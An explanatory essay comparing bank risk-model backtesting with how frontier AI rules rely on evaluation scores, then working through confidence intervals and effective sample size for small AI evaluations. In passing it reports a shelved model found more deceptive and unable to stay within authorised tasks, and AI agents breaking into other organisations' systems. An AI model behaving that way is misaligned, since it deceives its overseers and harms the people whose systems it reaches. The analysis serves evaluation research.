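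The evidence for this premise is thinner than for the others. Daníelsson's second example is the crash of 1987, when many investors followed the same automatic selling strategy, called portfolio insurance. He says regulation played no direct part in that crash. The example shows that a shared strategy can make a crisis worse, whether or not a regulator requires it. He also accepts that most banks would reduce their positions after a shock without any rule. His evidence that regulation adds to the effect is a theoretical model and an interpretation of the events of 1998, and he puts the burden of proof on the regulators. In 2000 he had conceded that rules might be less restrictive than they seem, since each bank builds its own model.

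### A loss expected 2.5 times a year

Regulators impose capital requirements mainly to prevent a systemic crisis, in which the whole banking system fails, but violations of a correct 99% VaR are routine and do not indicate whether a bank is close to bankruptcy. Daníelsson wrote in 2001 that no modern economy had experienced such a complete collapse, and that even a very carefully measured VaR would not have helped much in a near miss such as the Scandinavian banking crisis. He suspected that regulators chose 99% because more extreme levels seemed too difficult to model.

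Unlimited data on ordinary trading days would make the estimate of the 99% VaR perfect but would not fix this mismatch. A regulator who tried to estimate crisis risk directly would have far too few cases. The VoxEU column counts fewer than ten episodes of extreme international turmoil in half a century, each with its own causes.

The Basel Committee's 1996 rules set a bank's capital requirement at the higher of the previous day's VaR and three times its average VaR over the last 60 business days. According to the Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996), the factor of three was meant to turn a short-term loss estimate into a cushion for losses that build up over a long bad period, and to cover weaknesses in the models, including heavy tails and sudden changes in volatility. Many respondents to the Committee's consultation thought the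 factor was too high, and some argued that banks' models were precise enough to need no multiplier.

Daníelsson calls the factor of three arbitrary. Kaji and Kang (2020) note in *Controlling Tail Risk Measures with Estimation Error* that a well-known mathematical justification for it appeared only after regulators had adopted it. The factor is still large enough to cover the sampling error in VaR easily. Even at the low end of the 300-day interval for the heavier tail, where the estimate is 0.61 times the true VaR, tripling it gives 1.8 times the true VaR. But multiplying the forecasts does not make them more informative. A bank that underreports its VaR by 24% still holds 24% less capital than an honest bank with the same portfolio.

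The traffic light test is supposed to correct this by raising the multiplier from 3 to 3.4 after five violations and to 4 in the red zone. A model with five violations in 250 days appears to cover 98% of days. If returns follow a bell curve, VaR must rise by 14% to cover 99%, which calls for raising the multiplier by about 0.4. At the average tail index of US stocks, VaR must rise by 23%, which calls for raising the multiplier by 0.7. The Basel Committee acknowledged that heavy tails might require a larger increase than the bell curve implies. The penalty falls furthest short for the banks with the heaviest tails, which also have the most room to underreport.

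### Crude capital ratios

Daníelsson concluded in 2001 that, "given current technology", risk modelling could not be an effective part of regulatory design. He thought the models were too unreliable, risk was too hard to define and the incentives to game the rules were too complicated. He expected this to change, and saw every reason to believe that modelling could become an effective tool for regulators. In the meantime, if the authorities wanted banks to hold a minimum amount of capital, "crude capital adequacy ratios may be the only feasible way". He had been more certain in 2000, when he wrote that such ratios "are" the only way.

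A crude ratio requires capital equal to a fixed share of a bank's assets, however risky they are, so there is no tail to estimate and no VaR to underreport. The drawback is that a bank can take on more risk without holding more capital, because $10 billion of speculative loans requires as much capital as $10 billion of government bonds. Such a rule still involves some modelling. As the VoxEU column points out, a limit on lending implies a simple model in which more loans mean more risk. Daníelsson also described New Zealand as replacing minimum capital with a requirement that banks buy insurance, but he was unsure that this would work in a larger economy.

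Regulators can also combine the two approaches. Danielsson and Zhou cite a proposal for a leverage ratio, which ignores the riskiness of assets, as a safeguard where supervisors cannot tell which banks are dishonest. An output floor lets a bank use its own model but stops the resulting capital requirement from falling below a set share of what the regulator's standard formulas would give. Both limit how much a bank can gain by underreporting risk. But when the floor applies, a more accurate model no longer changes the bank's requirement.

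### Charging for estimation error

Kaji and Kang propose keeping the models and making banks hold extra capital for the uncertainty in them. Suppose a bank wants losses to exceed its reserves on no more than 5% of days. It allots one percentage point of that 5% to the chance that its estimate is too low, so it estimates the loss that it will exceed on only 4% of days. It then holds reserves equal to the upper end of the confidence interval for that loss. The chance of a loss larger than the reserves is at most 4% plus 1%, because such a loss requires either an unusually bad day or an unusually low estimate.

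Kaji and Kang tried this on two bank stocks and a Dow Jones index fund. With 293 days of data, the method raised the VaR-based reserve by 24% to 47% and the ES-based reserve by 57% to 66%. With 6,260 days, the increases were at most 15% and 17%. When nobody can compute a confidence interval, they suggest doubling the estimate.

This directly addresses the premise about imprecision, since a bank with less data has to hold more capital. The increases would be larger at the 99% level, where 293 days contain only about three tail observations instead of 15. But the guarantee depends on a valid confidence interval, and the intervals for ES in Christoffersen and Gonçalves's simulations were too narrow. The guarantee also fails if the bank tries several settings and picks the one with the smallest result, as a bank trying to save capital would want to do. The method doesn't protect against the options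 trick or against many banks selling at once.

### One noisy signal among several

Practitioners found this kind of criticism unhelpful. Jan-Peter Onstwedder, a risk manager, responded to an article by Danielsson in 2011 that he knew the models' shortcomings but still needed "something practical, objective, and understandable" to measure risk and enforce limits. He asked the critics to offer an alternative next time. The VoxEU column, written in reply, recommends simple models tested over several periods of turmoil, and a variety of models across the industry. It also casts doubt on whether the objectivity he wanted exists, arguing that users prefer a single number without a confidence interval because it looks more scientific, even though omitting the interval makes the number's reliability harder to judge.

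Danielsson and Zhou gave a fuller answer in 2017. They object to treating one carefully chosen forecast as approximately true, a habit they attribute to financial regulators and many internal auditors. They do not want banks to stop reporting risk estimates, even when only short samples are available. Their results support using a forecast as a noisy signal of risk, alongside other models and information from outside the models.

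They therefore advise users to report a 99% confidence interval with every estimate, decide in advance how much precision is enough, and choose the sample size and VaR level accordingly. If 250 or 500 days of data cannot provide that precision, they advise against attempting the estimate. They also recommend computing both VaR and ES at several levels, and choosing methods based on their performance at realistic sample sizes as well as their theoretical properties.

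A bank can follow this advice more easily than a regulator. Regulatory methods are public, inflexible and long-lived, so banks have years to learn their weak points. A bank, however, can keep its traders from knowing exactly how it monitors them. For this reason, Danielsson and Zhou advise against making banks use the same model for regulation and internal control. They ask whether regulation can discourage risk-taking at all when the estimates are so uncertain, and answer with "a qualified yes, but not with current methodologies". This is close to the position in the 2001 paper, which also rejected the methods of its day but allowed that better ones might work.

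### The Basel rules in 2026

The Basel Committee has since replaced its 1996 backtesting document, and much of the framework around it is still unsettled. The US proposals of March 2026 rescinded a disputed version from 2023, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) report in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that the new proposals set no deadline, so banks' risk teams will struggle to get the resources to start work. Wilkes (2026) describes in *Europe's next chore* how the US has also rejected the output floor, which leaves the EU with difficult decisions about its own.

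The EU's three years of relief are meant to give it time to see what the US and Britain do, according to Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026). The European Commission is also planning permanent changes to the new market risk rules, known in the industry as FRTB, to keep a level playing field with the US, according to *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* (Wilkes, 2026). It had not settled these changes by early December, when *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* (Wilkes, 2026) reported that it would probably drop a planned rebate for banks that use the standard formulas.

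The temporary relief has done little to persuade European banks to use their own models, according to Bautzer (2026) in *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption*. Banks that stay with the standard formulas do not base their capital requirements on their own VaR or ES forecasts, which is closer to what Daníelsson recommended in 2001. However, the EU's stated reason for changing its rules is competition with the US, not the accuracy of risk forecasts.

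## Which rules for frontier AI depend on evaluation results?

The Basel traffic light test specifies how long the test runs and how many violations raise a bank's capital requirement. No rule for frontier AI is as specific about its evaluations. The EU's main threshold is based on training compute, and the US state laws let companies set their own thresholds. The companies describe these mostly in words and judge for themselves whether a model has crossed them.

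### Company policies

Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. If a model passed a set capability level, such as biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, the company was supposed to adopt stricter safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, according to Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 of its policy (Anthropic, 2026).

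OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, sets two levels, High and Critical, for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI's staff test the model, an internal advisory group reviews the evidence, and the company's leaders decide. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" and uses early warning tests meant to detect when a model is approaching one.

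OpenAI's biology threshold is about uplift, meaning how much better people perform a task with a model's help than without it. Automated tests measure something easier to test, such as whether the model answers laboratory questions correctly, so someone has to judge how much uplift a given score implies. None of the three policies sets a minimum number of trials, a maximum width for the confidence interval or an acceptable rate of false clearances.

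### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would help companies and governments agree about risk. It planned to add safeguards when a model crossed a threshold, and to use its evidence to persuade others to act. In February 2026 it reported that this had mostly not happened. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but its evaluations left the company very unsure whether they had crossed it.

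Its example of this "zone of ambiguity" is biology. Anthropic's models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low. But passing isn't strong evidence that the risk is high, presumably because making a weapon takes more than knowledge. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

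More runs of the quick tests would not have helped, because a model that passes nearly all of them already has a fairly precise score. The doubt is about what that score implies for real attacks. Sampling error probably matters more in laboratory trials, which can measure uplift directly but need human participants.

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections without being sure they were needed. These protections are mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from making chemical and biological weapons. Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. Both companies chose to risk applying unnecessary safeguards rather than wrongly clear a model that needed them.

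That choice was practical because, Anthropic says, ASL-3 came at a reasonable cost. It expects that one company may be unable to achieve the safeguards for more capable models alone, and its doubts about its own results gave it a weak case for asking competitors to take part. Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It adds a roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic describes as public targets instead of hard commitments, and risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. Anthropic gives three reasons for the change: the ambiguity of its evaluation results, political resistance to regulation, and the difficulty of meeting the higher requirements alone. Anthropic is explaining why it loosened its own policy, so it has an interest in stressing how hard the old one was to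 apply.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

Test results can stop a release even when no law requires it. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI later wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

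These tests examined how the model tends to behave, whereas the High and Critical levels concern what a model can do. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision. If the result was a false alarm, it did little harm, because the company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

### The EU's compute threshold

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models. *Article 51* of the Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations computer chips perform. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

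Developers must estimate the compute figure themselves before the main training run starts, notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold, and report the figure to two significant digits. Test results play no part in this calculation. Developers can later use evidence such as benchmark results to contest the classification, and the extra duties that come with it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The burden of proof is on the developer, and the Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to exclude a model.

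A developer can win such a case by showing that its model does not match the most advanced models of the day. This is harder to measure than performance against a fixed level, because the scores on both sides of the comparison have sampling error and the standard rises as new models appear. The Commission specifies how precisely a developer must report its compute, but not how precisely it must report benchmark scores.

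The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the compute threshold. It must consider seven criteria, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*, including the model's size, training data, number of users, and results in benchmarks and evaluations. The annex has no minimum score and no formula for weighing the criteria. Its only numerical cut-off is for reach. The law presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

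Scores could become more important. The law lets the Commission add benchmarks to the compute threshold, and the experts who drafted the EU's Code of Practice warned in 2025 that hundreds of models might exceed 10^25 FLOP within a few years. One study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Commission's research centre, proposes an alternative that would reduce a model's results on a range of benchmarks to a simple measure of capability. It would use principal components analysis, a standard way to summarise many correlated measurements. If the Commission adopted a cut-off on that measure, a few points on a test could determine whether a developer has the extra duties.

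### What the Code of Practice requires

Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them using "standardised protocols", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. A technical standard could specify sample sizes, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. It points developers to the voluntary Code of Practice instead. Unlike following an official standard, following the Code does not create a legal presumption of compliance with the Act.

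The Code's chapter on systemic risk, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, requires each company to define its own tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. Companies must also explain how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

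If the risk isn't acceptable, the company may not proceed until it has made it so. It may have to withhold the model, restrict access or recall it, and it must then add safeguards and repeat the assessment. These strong consequences follow from the company's overall judgement of risk, and evaluation scores are only part of the evidence for that judgement. Under the Code, the company can even state its risk estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "critical".

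In making that judgement, companies have to include a safety margin, a gap between the level that triggers action and the level they believe to be dangerous. Measure 4.1 of the Code says that the margin must be appropriate to the risk and must allow for three kinds of uncertainty. The source of the risk may change, for example if a model becomes more capable after testing. The assessment may be wrong, and safeguards may fail or someone may get around them. Under assessment error, the Code mentions weak elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments. Past accuracy is the Code's closest equivalent to a bank's backtest, although a bank gets a new outcome to check every trading day.

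Sampling error is clearly a form of uncertainty in an assessment, though the Code doesn't mention it here. A company that runs 20 trials should therefore leave a wider margin than one that runs 2,000. Each company chooses the size of its margin and has to give details of it in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. By contrast, the Basel Committee applied the same factor of three to every bank, however much data the bank had.

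### The evaluation appendix

The Code's Appendix 3 requires evaluations to be rigorous, meaning accurate within the test setting, informative about the world outside it, and reproducible. Elicitation must be at least state of the art and match what the relevant attackers could achieve. Evaluators need suitable qualifications, enough computing power and sufficient access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. Companies must bring in independent evaluators unless the model qualifies for an exemption or they search properly and find no one qualified.

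Sample size appears only in the Code's glossary. Among many examples of how companies may demonstrate accuracy, it lists "large enough sample sizes" and measuring statistical significance and power (the chance that a test will detect a real effect). The Code gives no figures for any of these. It is more precise about staff time, giving at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. It also requires at least five randomly chosen examples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, but these are for the AI Office to read and are unrelated to how many trials the company runs.

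### An exemption that depends on scores

The Code relies most directly on scores in its exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models. A company can compare a new model with an older one that it has already found acceptable. If the new model qualifies, the company does not need independent evaluators for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates to its report.

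One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the old one on any relevant benchmark, "within a negligible margin of error". The other two are that the company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm and knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

Taken literally, the condition on scores would exclude most models that deserve the exemption. Suppose a new model is as capable as the old one and the company compares them on five independent benchmarks. Ignoring ties, the new model is equally likely to score higher or lower on each, so it has only about a 1 in 32 chance of scoring no higher than the old one on any of the five. The company therefore needs some allowance for chance, and under the Code it can disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially raise the risk.

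An allowance for chance can also let a more capable model qualify. On a benchmark of 100 questions, two equally capable models that each answer about half correctly could easily differ by up to 14 percentage points by chance, if their results are independent. If the allowance were that large, a model that is truly ten points better would usually qualify. Reducing the range to one point would take about 19,000 questions, though comparing the models' answers to the same questions would probably reduce that number. The Code calls for a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error but doesn't specify its size. This requirement suggests that a company with a small benchmark should require the new model to score clearly lower than the old one.

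### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models itself, restrict their availability in the EU and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The evaluation unit had only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), while the Code's drafters had wanted 100 in the AI safety unit.

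The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed two incidents in which their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites a Euronews report. These requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of model use. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. The requests are an early stage of enforcement and do not show how the AI Office would treat a company whose score is just below its own risk tier.

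### US state laws

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that includes the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It sets no capability threshold itself. New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish a framework. Neither law prescribes a sample size, a confidence interval or an error rate for evaluations.

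SB 53 gives the companies' thresholds some legal force, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to comply with its own framework. But the developer chooses the threshold and can change it if it publishes the new version with its reasons. The risk of fines also gives developers a reason to describe their thresholds vaguely, since a regulator would struggle to prove that a model had crossed a vague threshold.

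### Federal access to models

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the US government would get access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not create a licensing requirement. However, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

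Such a system could depend heavily on evaluations, because early access lets the government test a model before the public can use it. In early November, though, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Without published criteria, a developer cannot know what result would delay its model, and outsiders cannot check whether the tests are precise enough to justify a delay.

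### How far each rule depends on a score

| Rule | Who decides, and on what basis | Role of evaluation scores | Precision required of evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU exemption for similarly safe models | Company compares benchmark scores with an older model's | Direct, alongside two conditions that need judgement | "Negligible" error, undefined |
| EU Code's risk tiers | Company applies its own tiers and safety margin | Inform judgement | "Large enough" samples, as an example |
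| EU designation and contested classifications | Commission weighs several kinds of evidence | Inform judgement | None |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind policies | Company applies its own capability levels | Inform judgement | None |
| EU 10^25 FLOP presumption | Developer calculates training compute | None | Not applicable |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Developer publishes its own framework | None in the laws; company thresholds may use them | None |
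| US federal access arrangements | Government, on unpublished criteria | Unknown | None published |

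## What can a small number of trials show?

The rules for frontier AI let companies decide how many trials to run, but anyone can calculate what a given number of trials can show. An evaluation can be treated as n trials, each of which the model has the same unknown probability p of passing. If the trials are independent, the number of passes follows the binomial distribution, as the number of violations does in the Basel traffic light test. The evaluator knows the number of passes and wants to know p. In a test of dangerous skills, a low p is reassuring.

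### Ten passes, no passes, and no passes in 520

Suppose a model passes 10 of 20 tasks. The exact 95% interval for its true pass rate, calculated with the method that the statisticians Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, runs from 27% to 73%. If the true rate were 27%, the model would pass ten or more tasks only 2.5% of the time. If it were 73%, the model would pass ten or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The interval excludes rates below 27% and above 73% because they would make such a result even less likely.

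Now suppose the model fails all 20 tasks. Only the upper limit is in doubt, so it makes sense to use a one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5% chance of error on that side. If the model passes each task with probability p, it fails all 20 with probability (1 − p)^20, which falls to 5% when p is about 14%. The evaluator can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the model passes fewer than about one task in seven. This is a weak bound for a dangerous skill, because if p were 14%, an attacker who made 20 attempts of the same kind would succeed at least once 95% of the time.

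More trials lower the bound. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the example of AdvBench, a public set of 520 prompts designed to elicit harmful output from a model. If none of them succeeds, the upper bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174.

A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answers:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n

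The rule gives 15% for 20 trials and 0.58% for 520. It comes from medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who were reporting no deaths in their series of operations, and advised using it for more than 30 patients. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators also rely on it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that nobody in a trial has suffered.

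Because the bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, a clean result is much stronger evidence against common failures than against rare ones. By Kaur's figures, a model that produces harmful output on 1% of prompts would produce none in 520 prompts only 0.5% of the time. At a true rate of 0.1%, it would produce none 59% of the time, and at 0.01%, 95% of the time.

### Twenty tasks and a cut-off of ten

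The hypothetical company flags any model that passes at least 10 of 20 tasks. The binomial formula gives the chance of each outcome for models of different ability.

| True success rate | Flagged (10 or more passes) | Cleared (9 or fewer) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 95% |
| 40% | 24% | 76% |
| 45% | 41% | 59% |
| 50% | 59% | 41% |
| 55% | 75% | 25% |
| 60% | 87% | 13% |
| 70% | 98% | 2% |

The error rates at 40% and 60% differ because a score of exactly ten triggers the rule. With 20 tasks, moving the cut-off lowers one error rate only by raising the other. Lowering it to eight would reduce false clearances of the 60% model to 2%, but the rule would then flag the 40% model 58% of the time.

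It could instead act only when the whole 95% interval lies on one side of 50%. The model would have to pass 15 or more tasks to count as above the threshold, and 5 or fewer to count as below it. Scores from 6 to 14 would be inconclusive. A model with a true rate of 60% would score in that range 87% of the time, and one with a true rate of 30% would 58% of the time.

### Why the usual error bar fails

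The usual error bar extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed rate. It is called a normal approximation because it relies on the bell curve. It also uses the observed rate in place of the true rate when calculating the standard error. With thousands of trials, neither approximation causes much error.

Bowyer and colleagues used simulations to measure how small samples affect the accuracy of intervals. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), 80,000 in total, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. The 92.5% they found at 100 questions means that nominal 95% intervals missed the true rate 7.5% of the time instead of 5%, and they missed it more often at the smaller sizes.

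Bowyer and colleagues found zero-width error bars, which follow a perfect score or a score of zero, in real results from a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question mathematics competition. Bootstrapping, the resampling method that Danielsson and Zhou applied to stock returns, also produces them, because resampling 20 failures always gives 20 failures.

The 92.5% is an average over all possible success rates, and the error bar can be much less reliable at particular ones. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated exactly how often the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate. For a true rate of 50%, it does so 95.1% of the time with 17 trials, 90.4% with 18, and 91.9% with 40. For a true rate of 0.5%, the figure climbs to 94.5% at 591 trials and drops to 79.2% at 592. The drop occurs because the interval around one success, a common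 result at that rate, just reaches 0.5% with 591 trials and just falls short with 592.

A rule of thumb such as "use at least 30 trials" therefore offers little protection, especially when the true rate is close to zero, as developers hope it is for dangerous capabilities.

### Exact, Wilson and Bayesian intervals

The Wilson interval, one of the two replacements that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, keeps the bell curve but computes the standard error from each candidate value of p instead of from the observed rate. A value stays in the interval if the observed rate is within 1.96 of *its* standard errors. Solving for p, with z = 1.96 and p̂ for the observed rate, gives

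(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The term z²/4n² keeps the interval from vanishing when p̂ is 0 or 1.

The Bayesian alternative starts with a prior, which is an assumption about the success rate p, and updates it with the results. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, under which every success rate is equally likely. After s successes and f failures, the updated belief is a Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) distribution, and the interval covers its middle 95%.

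The table gives two-sided 95% intervals for the three results. Their upper ends are slightly higher than the one-sided bounds of 14% and 0.57%, because the intervals allow only a 2.5% chance of error on each side.

| Result | Normal approximation | Exact | Wilson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 28% to 72% | 27% to 73% | 30% to 70% | 30% to 70% |
| 0 of 20 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 17% | 0% to 16% | 0.1% to 16% |
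| 0 of 520 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.71% | 0% to 0.73% | 0.005% to 0.71% |

The exact interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but it is often wider than necessary. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" and prefer the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for 40 trials or fewer.

*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends Wilson intervals for testing AI agents and says their coverage is close to the nominal level with as few as three runs, even for rates near 0 or 1. This is slightly too generous, because Brown and colleagues found a narrow range of very low rates, around 0.18/n (just under 0.9% with 20 trials), where the Wilson interval contains the true rate only about 84% of the time. A model with such a low rate will occasionally pass one trial by luck, and the interval then starts just above its true rate.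 This error makes the model look too capable, so it can cause a false alarm but not a false clearance.

The Bayesian interval depends on the prior, and the choice matters when there are no successes. Brown and colleagues use the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior does. For 0 successes in 20 trials, the upper limit is 12% with the Jeffreys prior and 16% with the uniform prior. Statisticians consider both priors neutral. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that priors considered neutral can lead to conflicting conclusions in this situation, and argues for a prior that uses what the analyst already knows. A regulator may not want to accept a developer's view of what is already known about its own model.

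The exact interval's guarantee is probably worth a few extra percentage points of width in a rule meant to prevent false clearances. But for a result of 10 out of 20, no sound method gives an interval much narrower than 40 points.

### Effective sample size

All these calculations assume independent trials. But evaluation trials often come in clusters, such as repeated attempts at one task or prompts written from one template, and results within a cluster tend to be similar. For example, a model that fails a task once will probably fail it again. The correlation ρ measures this similarity. It is 0 if one result doesn't help predict the others in its cluster, and 1 if results within a cluster are always the same.

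For clusters of m trials each, the variance of the score is larger than independent trials would give by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is the number of trials divided by the design effect. Suppose an evaluation has 500 prompts, written as 25 variations on each of 20 templates, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the 500 prompts carry as much information as about 147 independent ones. An error bar that ignores the clusters is too narrow and should be 1.8 times as wide.

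Repeated attempts at the same task can be strongly correlated. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. The median correlation between attempts at the same problem was 0.744, which gives a design effect of about 4, so a model's 495 attempts provided about as much information as 124 independent ones. Intervals that treated every attempt as independent were about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems. With corrected intervals, Zhou and colleagues could not distinguish between the two models in 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs in their ranking.

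More repeats would hardly have helped. With N tasks, the effective sample size cannot exceed N/ρ, however often the model attempts each one. At a correlation (ρ) of 0.744, the company's 20 tasks could provide no more information than 27 independent trials. Zhou and colleagues calculate that, compared with running each problem once, unlimited repeats would narrow the interval by 14% for the median model and 23% at most. The company has to write more tasks to learn how a model does on tasks of this kind in general.

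These figures come from one benchmark, on which most problems were either easy or too hard for a given model. Zhou and colleagues also used a low temperature, which makes a model's output vary less between runs. More variable output or more moderately hard problems would lower the correlation and make repeats more useful.

Repeats improve an estimate of benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on these particular tasks. For that purpose, the interval that treats all attempts as independent was about twice as wide as necessary. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) notes that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran a 30-question mathematics test ten times per model. The repeats reduce the noise in a model's score on those 30 questions, but they are not equivalent to testing it on 300 different questions.

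The correction can be even larger. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) tested how models reason in strategic games, and many of its trials shared a prompt and a game history. Intervals that accounted for this were a median of 4.1 times as wide as Wilson intervals, which treat trials as independent. An interval 4.1 times as wide corresponds to an effective sample about one-seventeenth of the nominal size.

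Correcting for clusters is difficult in small samples. Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered questions and found that the standard adjustment to the error bar still gave intervals that missed the true value too often. Only a Bayesian model that represented the clusters explicitly was reliable at every sample size. Kaur advises against putting the effective sample size into the exact formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials, and recommends modeling the correlation instead.

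If no trial succeeds, the results are identical within and between clusters, so they contain no information about ρ. Suppose a 520-prompt test contains 20 prompts from each of 26 templates, and none succeeds. If the prompts are independent, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.57%. If all prompts from one template always give the same result, there are effectively only 26 trials and the bound is 11%. The evaluator needs evidence from other models or other tests to determine where the bound lies between these two figures.

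### One success and many failures

A model that writes a working exploit for a program it has never seen has shown that it can write such exploits, but one that fails may lack the skill, or it may have been unlucky or had the wrong tools. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one.

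Their main example is a test of whether models can exploit buffer overflows, a common type of security flaw. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of them. Researchers on the Naptime project then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. With it, the model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. A confidence interval applies only to the success rate under the test's conditions, which attackers can change.

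A success is conclusive only if someone has verified it. A model that guesses at random on 20 multiple-choice questions with four options each will get at least one right 99.7% of the time. Even a genuine success shows only that the model can do the task, not how often it does or whether it would succeed outside the test.

Kaur disputes the idea that a failure to find harm is always weak evidence. The strength of evidence here means how much more probable a result is under one hypothesis than under another. Kaur compares harm rates of 1% and 0.5% and calculates that, on a logarithmic scale, finding no harmful outputs in 520 prompts is 1.4 times as strong as finding one. The calculation is correct, but both results favour the lower rate, because a 1% rate would produce about five harmful outputs. For rarer harms, a single harmful output favours the higher rate instead. If the lower rate is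 still half the higher, the single harmful output becomes stronger evidence than finding none once the higher rate is below about 0.13%.

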